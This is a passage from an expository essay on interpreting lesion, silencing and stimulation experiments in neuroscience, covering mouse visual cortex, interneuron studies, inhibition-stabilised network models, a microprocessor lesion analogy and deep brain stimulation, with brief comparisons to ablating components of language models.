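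A behaviour can even recover after severe interference with an area known to be essential to it. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023) reports that permanently muting a large share of HVC's inhibitory neurons in zebra finches disrupted their songs for 30 to 90 days. The songs then returned to something very close to the original, although some features of HVC's activity were still abnormal. This recovery doesn't show that song is independent of HVC. The case is weaker than recovery from a complete lesion would be, though, because the rest of HVC was still there.

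The same ambiguity affects research on stroke patients. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, point out that undamaged tissue can function badly because it is connected to the damaged region, and that symptoms often change over time. They ask whether a region still counts as necessary if the symptoms last only until surviving circuits adapt. They prefer to call it "critical", which implies only that damage there affects processing and may cause symptoms at some point. Recovery does show that the surviving tissue is sufficient for the behaviour once it has had time to change.

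### Silencing mouse visual cortex for a whole session

In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023) designed a test that could separate the two roles even when behaviour recovers. They trained mice to lick when a striped pattern appeared on a screen and measured how much contrast the mice needed to detect it. They studied V1, the primary visual cortex.

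They first removed V1 from seven mice. Detection got much worse the next day, then improved substantially over about a week but didn't return to normal. The lesion also killed many neurons in the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals to V1. The remaining deficit could have come from this secondary damage, so the lesion couldn't show what V1 itself contributes.

The main experiment avoided permanent damage. In 13 mice, the researchers silenced V1 with light, much as Fetsch and colleagues had silenced MT neurons, in three stages:

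1. For six days, they silenced V1 on a third of the trials, for about two seconds at a time.
2. For six days, they silenced V1 throughout each session, which lasted 57 minutes on average. V1 worked normally between sessions.
3. They then went back to silencing a third of the trials, and analysed four days of this.

Brief silencing severely impaired detection in the first stage. By the end of the second stage, the mice did about as well with V1 silenced as on trials without the light. How fast they recovered is unclear. The main text reports that performance improved substantially on the first full day, but according to the statistics in a figure legend, it was still significantly worse than normal that day. When brief silencing resumed, the impairment returned on the first day.

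The return of the deficit is the most informative result, because the possible explanations for the recovery make different predictions about it.

| Explanation for the recovery | Start of each whole-session day | Return to brief silencing |
|---|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and another area recalibrates for good | normal | no deficit |
| V1 is permissive, and the recalibration wears off between sessions | impaired | deficit |
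| V1 is instructive, and the mice permanently switch to another source | normal | no deficit |
| V1 is instructive, and the mice use another source only while V1 stays off | normal | deficit |
| Observed | normal | deficit |

Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice get the information for this task from V1 by default, and use another source only when V1 is unavailable for long enough. Recovery under silencing wouldn't have been enough to show this, since all four explanations predict it.

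A permissive role is still possible if other areas can recalibrate within minutes. The researchers checked for a deficit at the start of a session by averaging over the first fifth of it, about 11 minutes, and that average might not show a deficit lasting two or three minutes. But on the day before the second stage began, the mice had half a session of continuous silencing and didn't clearly improve. A permissive role therefore requires the extra assumption that recalibration is slow at first and becomes much faster with experience, which is possible.

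The silencing was also incomplete. Recordings in three mice showed that continuous light lowered V1's firing by 76 percent, compared with 83 percent for brief light. The mice may have learned to use the weak remaining signal. If so, V1 was instructive throughout, and there is less reason to think that another area took over. The partial recovery of the mice with no V1 is better evidence for another source.

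Continuous silencing may not mimic a lesion well either. Quintana and colleagues describe an earlier study in which mice could tell tones apart again within hours of losing auditory cortex, but did not recover this ability when light silenced the area for a similar time. The lesion may have triggered compensation that silencing did not.

"Instructive" also has a different meaning here. Otchy and colleagues reserve it for information the system can't get elsewhere. Quintana and colleagues apply it to whatever normally supplies the information, even if a substitute exists. Their results indicate that V1 is instructive in this second sense but not in the first, because the mice eventually got the information elsewhere.

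### Raised and lowered activity next to a silenced patch

Silencing can also have side effects much closer to the target. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021) used light to silence a small patch of V1 in two monkeys that were trying to detect faint striped patterns. On half of the trials, the light came on with the pattern for 300 milliseconds and lowered firing next to the optical fibre by about a quarter. They also recorded 214 neurons or small groups of neurons about 0.3 millimetres away whose firing changed when the light was on.

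| Change in firing 0.3 mm away | Share |
|---|---|
| Lower at all contrasts | 42.5% |
| Higher at low contrasts, lower at high ones | 28.5% |
| Lower at low contrasts, higher at high ones | 20.1% |
| Higher at all contrasts | 8.9% |

Stray light can't easily explain these changes. The distant neurons would have carried the light-sensitive protein too, so light reaching them should have suppressed them even when the screen was blank, but it didn't. In the distant neurons whose firing fell, the drop also took 93 milliseconds, compared with 31 next to the fibre. The effect must have travelled through connections between neurons. Excitatory neurons drive inhibitory ones as well as each other, so silencing a patch of them can reduce the inhibition of some neighbours and the excitation of others. A simple model reproduced all four patterns by varying only how strongly the input from the silenced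 patch depended on contrast.

These side effects could change what the animal does. Suppose a monkey reports a pattern when two patches of cortex together fire more than 30 spikes, and each normally fires 20. Light reduces the first patch to 12. If the second patch stays at 20, the total is 32 and the monkey still reports the pattern. If the second falls to 15, the total is 27 and the monkey misses it. An experimenter who recorded only the first patch would see the same silencing both times and couldn't explain why the monkey's reports differed.

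Andrei and colleagues found some evidence for this. In ten sessions, most of the affected neurons at the distant site fired less at every contrast, and the monkeys reported the faintest pattern on 9.3 percent of trials with the light and 19.5 percent without it. In the other 11 sessions, where the side effects were mixed, the light made no significant difference. The evidence is tentative because the researchers sorted the sessions by side effect instead of controlling the side effects, and the drop in the first group was significant only for the faintest pattern (p = 0.04).

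### Transistors that only one game seems to need

These methods are hard to judge on brains because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on a system that engineers understand completely. Their simulation reproduced each of the 3,510 main transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor family behind the Apple I and an early Atari games console. The "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

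They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game got far enough to draw its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that the chip's design doesn't reserve any of them for particular programs.

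Suppose one transistor helps to carry a digit when the chip adds two large numbers. If Donkey Kong does such a sum before its first picture and the other two games don't, damaging the transistor stops only Donkey Kong. This shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor to start, but not what the transistor is for. A fourth game that did the same kind of sum would fail too. Space Invaders might also fail a minute later, which the test would miss because it ended at the first picture.

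Jonas and Kording's simulation forced each transistor permanently on, which is closer to saturating it than to removing it, as they describe it. A transistor stuck on can connect wires that should be separate and so send false signals to the rest of the chip. Some of the 1,560 that stopped every game might have done less harm if they had been stuck off. A transistor that is normally on while a game starts would appear to do nothing when forced on, much as zeroing had little effect on English neurons whose usual output was close to zero.

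Starting a video game is arguably a poor choice of task because it involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that the lesions could have produced more meaningful results if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, and that controlling exactly which code was running would have helped. Better theories would help too, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could look for one and test it as a unit. But Jonas and Kording doubt that neuroscientists can often find behaviours that use only one kind of computation, and they argue that locating a function is only a first step towards understanding it.

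Research on hearing suggests that both improvements matter. Slonina and colleagues report that damage to auditory cortex severely impairs animals' ability to distinguish rising from falling tones when both cover the same range of frequencies. The impairment is mild when the ranges only partly overlap, because an animal can then solve the task using only the first or last frequency. The choice of area also matters. Researchers had often attributed a large loss of sound localisation to primary auditory cortex, but cooling it alone had a smaller effect than also cooling a neighbouring area that such experiments often silence by accident.

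In the cortex of mice, each whisker has its own cluster of neurons, called a barrel. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* (2022) reports that lesions of only one or two barrels, containing around 10,000 neurons, permanently impaired the mice's ability to tell where an object was, but not their ability to tell whether one was there. A temporary disturbance of other areas can't explain a permanent deficit, and a general loss of touch or motivation should have affected both tasks. However, this is only a single dissociation, and locating an object may be harder than detecting it.

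## Exciting and silencing the same cells

A researcher who doubts the result of a silencing experiment can excite the same cells and check whether the effect reverses. In MT, stimulation and silencing biased monkeys' choices in opposite directions. But the two methods don't necessarily have equal and opposite effects, even when both work as intended, because the results depend on how active the cells already were and how the neurons around them respond.

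### Two types of inhibitory neuron in auditory cortex

Most neurons in the cortex excite other neurons, but a minority, called interneurons, mostly inhibit them. Phillips and Hasenstaub (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of activating and inactivating cortical interneurons*, compared two types of interneuron, one that makes the molecule somatostatin and one that makes parvalbumin. They bred four groups of mice. For each type, green light silenced the cells in one group and blue light excited them in another. The researchers played tones of different pitches to the awake mice while recording from single neurons in auditory cortex, and turned on the light in randomly chosen trials.

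For each recorded neuron, they compared the responses to every tone with and without the light, and fitted a straight line:

rate with light = slope × rate without light + constant

A slope above 1 means that the light multiplied the neuron's responses, which is a change in gain. A positive constant means that the light added the same amount of firing in response to every tone, which weakens the neuron's tuning because its preferred tones stand out less.

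Silencing somatostatin cells raised the slope more, while silencing parvalbumin cells raised the constant more. The researchers also measured how much information a neuron's spike count carried about which tone had played. Silencing somatostatin cells increased this information, and silencing parvalbumin cells decreased it. The results suggest that somatostatin cells scale responses down, while parvalbumin cells remove spikes that have little to do with the tone.

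Exciting the two types, however, showed no statistically significant difference in the slopes, the constants or the information, so a researcher who had only excited the cells might have concluded that both types do the same job. Weak excitation probably doesn't explain the similarity, because the two types also looked alike in the neurons that the light suppressed most.

### Why the effects are not mirror images

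Phillips and Hasenstaub explain the mismatch with a model in which a neuron adds up the activity of several input neurons, and the interneurons act on those inputs. The inputs' firing rates can't go below zero. In an example with invented numbers, three inputs each fire at 4 for the neuron's preferred tone. For another tone, one input fires at 4 and the other two are silent but would fire with any extra drive. One type of interneuron subtracts from each input's firing rate, and the other divides it.

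| Intervention | Effect on each input | Total, preferred tone | Total, other tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 12 | 4 |
| Silence the subtracting type | add 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Silence the dividing type | multiply by 1.5 | 18 | 6 |
| Excite the subtracting type | subtract 2, but not below 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Excite the dividing type | divide by 2 | 6 | 2 |

Silencing the cells distinguishes the two types, but exciting them gives identical results. Subtraction can't lower the two silent inputs any further, so it reduces the total from 12 to 6 for the preferred tone and from 4 to 2 for the other. Division would also halve both totals.

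With more background activity, excitation would distinguish the types too. If every input fired 2 more for both tones, the totals would start at 18 and 10. Subtracting 2 from each input would give 12 and 4, while dividing by 2 would give 9 and 5. A difference in background firing or light strength could therefore change what a researcher concludes about the same cells.

Excitation also recruits cells that normally fire little. Eight of the likely interneurons fired fewer than 5 spikes a second during the tones, but often well over 30 with the blue light on. Silencing can't have much effect on such cells, because they already fire so little. Across all the likely interneurons, the light increased background firing by a larger factor than it increased responses to tones. Many of the added spikes therefore carried no information about the tone and may have masked the cells' normal contribution.

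The recordings don't show how much each explanation matters. The researchers left out tones for which the recorded neuron barely fired, so if the mismatch arose because firing rates can't fall below zero, that limit must have acted on the neuron's inputs, which they didn't record separately. *Patterned perturbation of inhibition can reveal the dynamical structure of neural processing* also names this limit as a source of conflicting results about interneurons, and finds in simulations that reducing the drive to inhibitory cells is more informative than increasing it.

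### Brainstem neurons that tilt the body

Exciting cells can sometimes reveal what they do. In *Role of CaMKIIa reticular neurons of caudal medulla in control of posture*, Zelenin, Lyalka and colleagues (2025) studied brainstem neurons that help mice keep their backs upright. They gave these neurons an artificial receptor on one side of the brain, then used a drug to excite the neurons in some mice and suppress them in others.

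Standing mice leaned towards the side with the more active neurons. Exciting one side tilted the trunk towards that side by an average of 32 degrees from its normal position, and silencing one side tilted it 13 degrees away from that side. On a platform that rocked from side to side, the mice still corrected their posture about as effectively as before, but towards the new tilted position instead of the vertical. This suggests the imbalance changed the posture the mice were trying to maintain, not their ability to maintain it.

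Zelenin and colleagues describe the effects of silencing in standing mice as almost four times smaller than those of excitation. This fits their measure of how much longer one hind leg was than the other, which changed by 0.25 under excitation and 0.07 under silencing. But tilt changed only about two and a half times as much under excitation as under silencing.

They infer that the neurons are only moderately active when a mouse stands still. Suppose each side can fire at any rate from 0 to 20. If both sides are at 5, silencing one creates a difference of 5, while driving it to its maximum creates a difference of 15. If both are at 18, silencing one creates a difference of 18, while driving it to its maximum creates a difference of only 2. Silencing had some effect in standing mice, so the neurons can't have been inactive.

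During walking, silencing shifted the spine sideways by an average of 5.5 percent of half the body's width, and excitation shifted it by 5.6 percent. The effect of excitation was less consistent across the five mice tested, and only the shift from silencing was statistically significant. The researchers take this difference in significance as a sign that walking makes the neurons much more active, although the average shifts were almost the same size. Both interventions significantly changed the position of the hind legs, by 0.11 for silencing and 0.14 for excitation.

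The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the advantage of excitation largely disappeared during walking. Greater activity in the neurons during walking could explain this, but the researchers did not record that activity in either condition, and they note that the drug may not have driven the neurons to their limits. Recordings from standing and walking mice would test the explanation directly.

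### When exciting cells lowers their firing

So far, exciting cells has meant making them fire more. In a network with strong feedback, extra drive can make the cells that receive it fire less. The simplest model has one excitatory population, with activity E, and one inhibitory population, with activity I. Each population's activity settles at the sum of its inputs, as long as that sum is positive. Let the connection weights be 2 from E to E, 2 from I to E, 2 from E to I, and 1 from I to I. With outside drives a and b,

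- E = 2E − 2I + a
- I = 2E − I + b

If the inhibitory cells could not respond, E would be unstable. A rise of 1 in E would give E 2 more units of input, more than it needs to sustain the rise, so its activity would keep growing. In the full network, the rise in E also excites the inhibitory cells, which bring E back down, so the network is called inhibition-stabilised. With these weights, the network is stable if the inhibitory cells respond quickly enough, with a time constant less than twice that of the excitatory cells.

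Now add one unit of drive to the inhibitory cells and write ΔE and ΔI for the changes once the network has settled:

1. The first equation gives ΔE = 2ΔE − 2ΔI, so ΔE = 2ΔI.
2. The second gives ΔI = 2ΔE − ΔI + 1, so 2ΔI = 2ΔE + 1.
3. Putting the first result into the second gives 2ΔI = 4ΔI + 1, so ΔI = −0.5 and ΔE = −1.

The inhibitory cells fire more at first. This suppresses the excitatory cells, which then also excite one another less. By the time the network settles, the inhibitory cells have gained 1 unit of outside drive, lost 2 units of input from the excitatory cells, and gained 0.5 because they inhibit one another less. Their net input has fallen by 0.5, so they fire less than they did before the added drive. Researchers call this the paradoxical effect.

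The effect depends on how strongly the excitatory cells excite one another. If the weight from E to E were 0.5 instead of 2, the same unit of drive would lower E by 0.4 and raise I by 0.1. *Control of Inhibition-Stabilized Oscillations in Wilson-Cowan Networks with Homeostatic Plasticity* reports the same reversal in simulations with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. In an isolated, stable network of this kind, the effect appears whenever the weight is above 1.

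The paradoxical effect also ends when the drive is strong enough to silence the excitatory cells. With a = 14 and b = 4, the original network settles at E = 10 and I = 12, and extra drive to the inhibitory cells has these effects:

| Extra drive to inhibitory cells | E | I |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 20 | 0 | 12 |
| 30 | 0 | 17 |

Taking drive away from the inhibitory cells makes them fire more. With 20 extra units of drive, they fire at exactly their normal rate, although the excitatory cells have stopped firing. A researcher who recorded only the inhibitory cells at that strength would conclude that the stimulation had no effect.

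### Evidence from mouse cortex

In *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*, Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020) looked for the paradoxical effect in mice whose inhibitory neurons all responded to blue light. They recorded 167 neurons in V1 while the awake mice viewed a grey screen. To identify which were inhibitory, they later applied drugs that block communication between neurons, so that the light could excite only the cells that responded to it directly. Under the drugs, 56 neurons fired more when the light was on.

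Before the drugs, most of these 56 neurons had fired less under weak light. Their average firing rose briefly, peaking 7 milliseconds after the light came on, and dropped below normal after 13 milliseconds. The rise added only about 0.03 spikes per neuron each time. Under stronger light, once the excitatory neurons were nearly silent, the inhibitory neurons' firing increased again.

The model predicts both the brief rise and the later reversal, which together are better evidence for it than the drop alone. One group of inhibitory neurons suppressing another could also cause a drop, but wouldn't easily explain why the firing recovered just as the excitatory neurons fell silent. Sanzeni and colleagues found the same pattern in areas for touch and movement. Their best fit of the two-population model to the V1 data had an E-to-E weight of 2.56, well above 1.

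The result also depends on how many inhibitory neurons the light excites. When the researchers used a virus to make parvalbumin cells sensitive to light, only 22 of 42 identified cells fired less under weak light, and the average firing rate barely changed. In mice bred so that most or all parvalbumin cells were sensitive, 24 of 27 fired less. The virus had reached about half as many cells. In the model, inhibitory cells that don't receive the extra drive fire less and so inhibit the others less, which can cancel the paradoxical effect.

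This matters for silencing experiments too, because researchers often silence a patch of cortex by exciting its inhibitory neurons. In *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) found this method more effective than using light-driven pumps to suppress neurons directly. It can work even if the inhibitory neurons end up firing less than usual. A researcher who identifies the stimulated cells by looking for increased firing, as Phillips and Hasenstaub did, would miss any that fired less.

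*Inhibitory-stabilization is sufficient for history-dependent computation in a randomly connected attractor network* lists paradoxical responses in other species and areas, including rat hippocampus and the visual cortex of cats and ferrets, and treats such a response as sufficient evidence that inhibition stabilises a network. Wu and Miller (2026), in *Inter-regional interactions uncouple within-region inhibition stabilization and paradoxical responses*, show mathematically that a paradoxical response in a single brain area isn't sufficient evidence that inhibition stabilises that area, because its excitatory cells can also excite or inhibit themselves through other areas.

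If the other areas would be stable with this area's excitatory cells held fixed, the condition for a paradoxical response becomes

local weight from E to E + feedback through other areas > 1

A local weight of 0.5 and feedback of 0.8 add up to 1.3, so the area responds paradoxically even though its own excitatory cells would be stable without inhibition. If the local weight is 1.5 and the feedback is −0.8, the sum is 0.7, so the response is ordinary even though the area needs inhibition to be stable. The results from mouse cortex are therefore good evidence of strong feedback, but weaker evidence that all of it lies within the illuminated area.

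### Stimulation that acts like a lesion

Very strong stimulation raises a similar problem, because its effects can resemble those of destroying the tissue. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease and severe tremor with deep brain stimulation, which sends rapid electrical pulses through an implanted electrode. *Penfield's Prediction* (Murrow, 2014) recounts that it began in 1987 as an alternative to surgically destroying small parts of the brain. At the usual targets, such as the subthalamic nucleus, stimulation relieves symptoms much as a small lesion does.

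At other sites, stimulation has the opposite effect. If the electrode is too far to one side, or the current is too strong, the pulses can reach fibres that carry commands to the muscles, and the patient's limbs and face contract. A lesion there would cause weakness. Stimulating the optic tract makes patients see flashes of light. Murrow gives examples of both effects in cell bodies and in fibres, so the difference doesn't depend simply on which of the two is stimulated.

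An early explanation was depolarisation block, in which pulses that come too fast hold a neuron's cell body in a state where it can't fire again. Maximum drive would then silence the cell. But the neuron's outgoing fibre, or axon, can keep firing in time with the pulses even when the cell body can't. When researchers stimulated the subthalamic nucleus in rats, they found more glutamate, the chemical messenger it releases, in an area it sends signals to. In monkeys with symptoms of Parkinson's disease, stimulation made neurons in a target area fire faster. Both results suggest that the nucleus's output increased, so a block of the cell bodies can't be the whole explanation.

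Another explanation is that stimulation replaces the neurons' output with a regular signal that carries no information. Suppose a neuron's firing rate normally varies between 20 and 60 spikes a second, and the pulses hold its axon at 130. Its target cells receive more spikes than before, but those spikes no longer reflect what the neuron would have been doing. Holding a component of a language model at a high value destroys information in the same way. In Parkinson's disease the lost signal is abnormal, so losing it could help the patient.

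This "informational lesion" explains why added activity can resemble damage, but not why it does so only at some sites. Murrow hypothesises that the difference depends on timing. In circuits that must synchronise with others, the extra spikes would arrive at the wrong moments and act as noise. In circuits that work independently, such as the path from the brain to the muscles, they would pass through and have their usual effect. A simpler possibility is that some targets respond mainly to the amount of input and others to its pattern. A muscle, for example, contracts when it receives more spikes, whether or not they carry information. Researchers have proposed many other mechanisms, including depletion of chemical messengers and stimulation of nearby fibres, and several may operate at once.

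Even at one site, stimulation may resemble a lesion for some behaviours and not for others. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Modulates Reward-Related Behavior* (Vachez and Creed, 2020) reviewed 46 experiments on how rodents seek rewards such as sugar or cocaine. Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus reduced reward seeking in 10 of 19 experiments, had no effect in 8 and increased it in one. Lesions and drugs that silence the nucleus had no consistent effect. If stimulation simply removed the nucleus's contribution, all three methods should have given similar results. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments used different tasks and rewards, and the current may have spread to neighbouring areas.

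Experimenters can set a component's activity directly in a language model, but in a brain they control only the current, light or drug dose they apply. The same increase in any of these can make cells fire more, make them fire less, or stop their cell bodies from firing while their axons keep firing. Researchers therefore need to record what the cells did during the intervention, and ideally what reached the cells they send signals to, before concluding anything from raising or lowering their activity.
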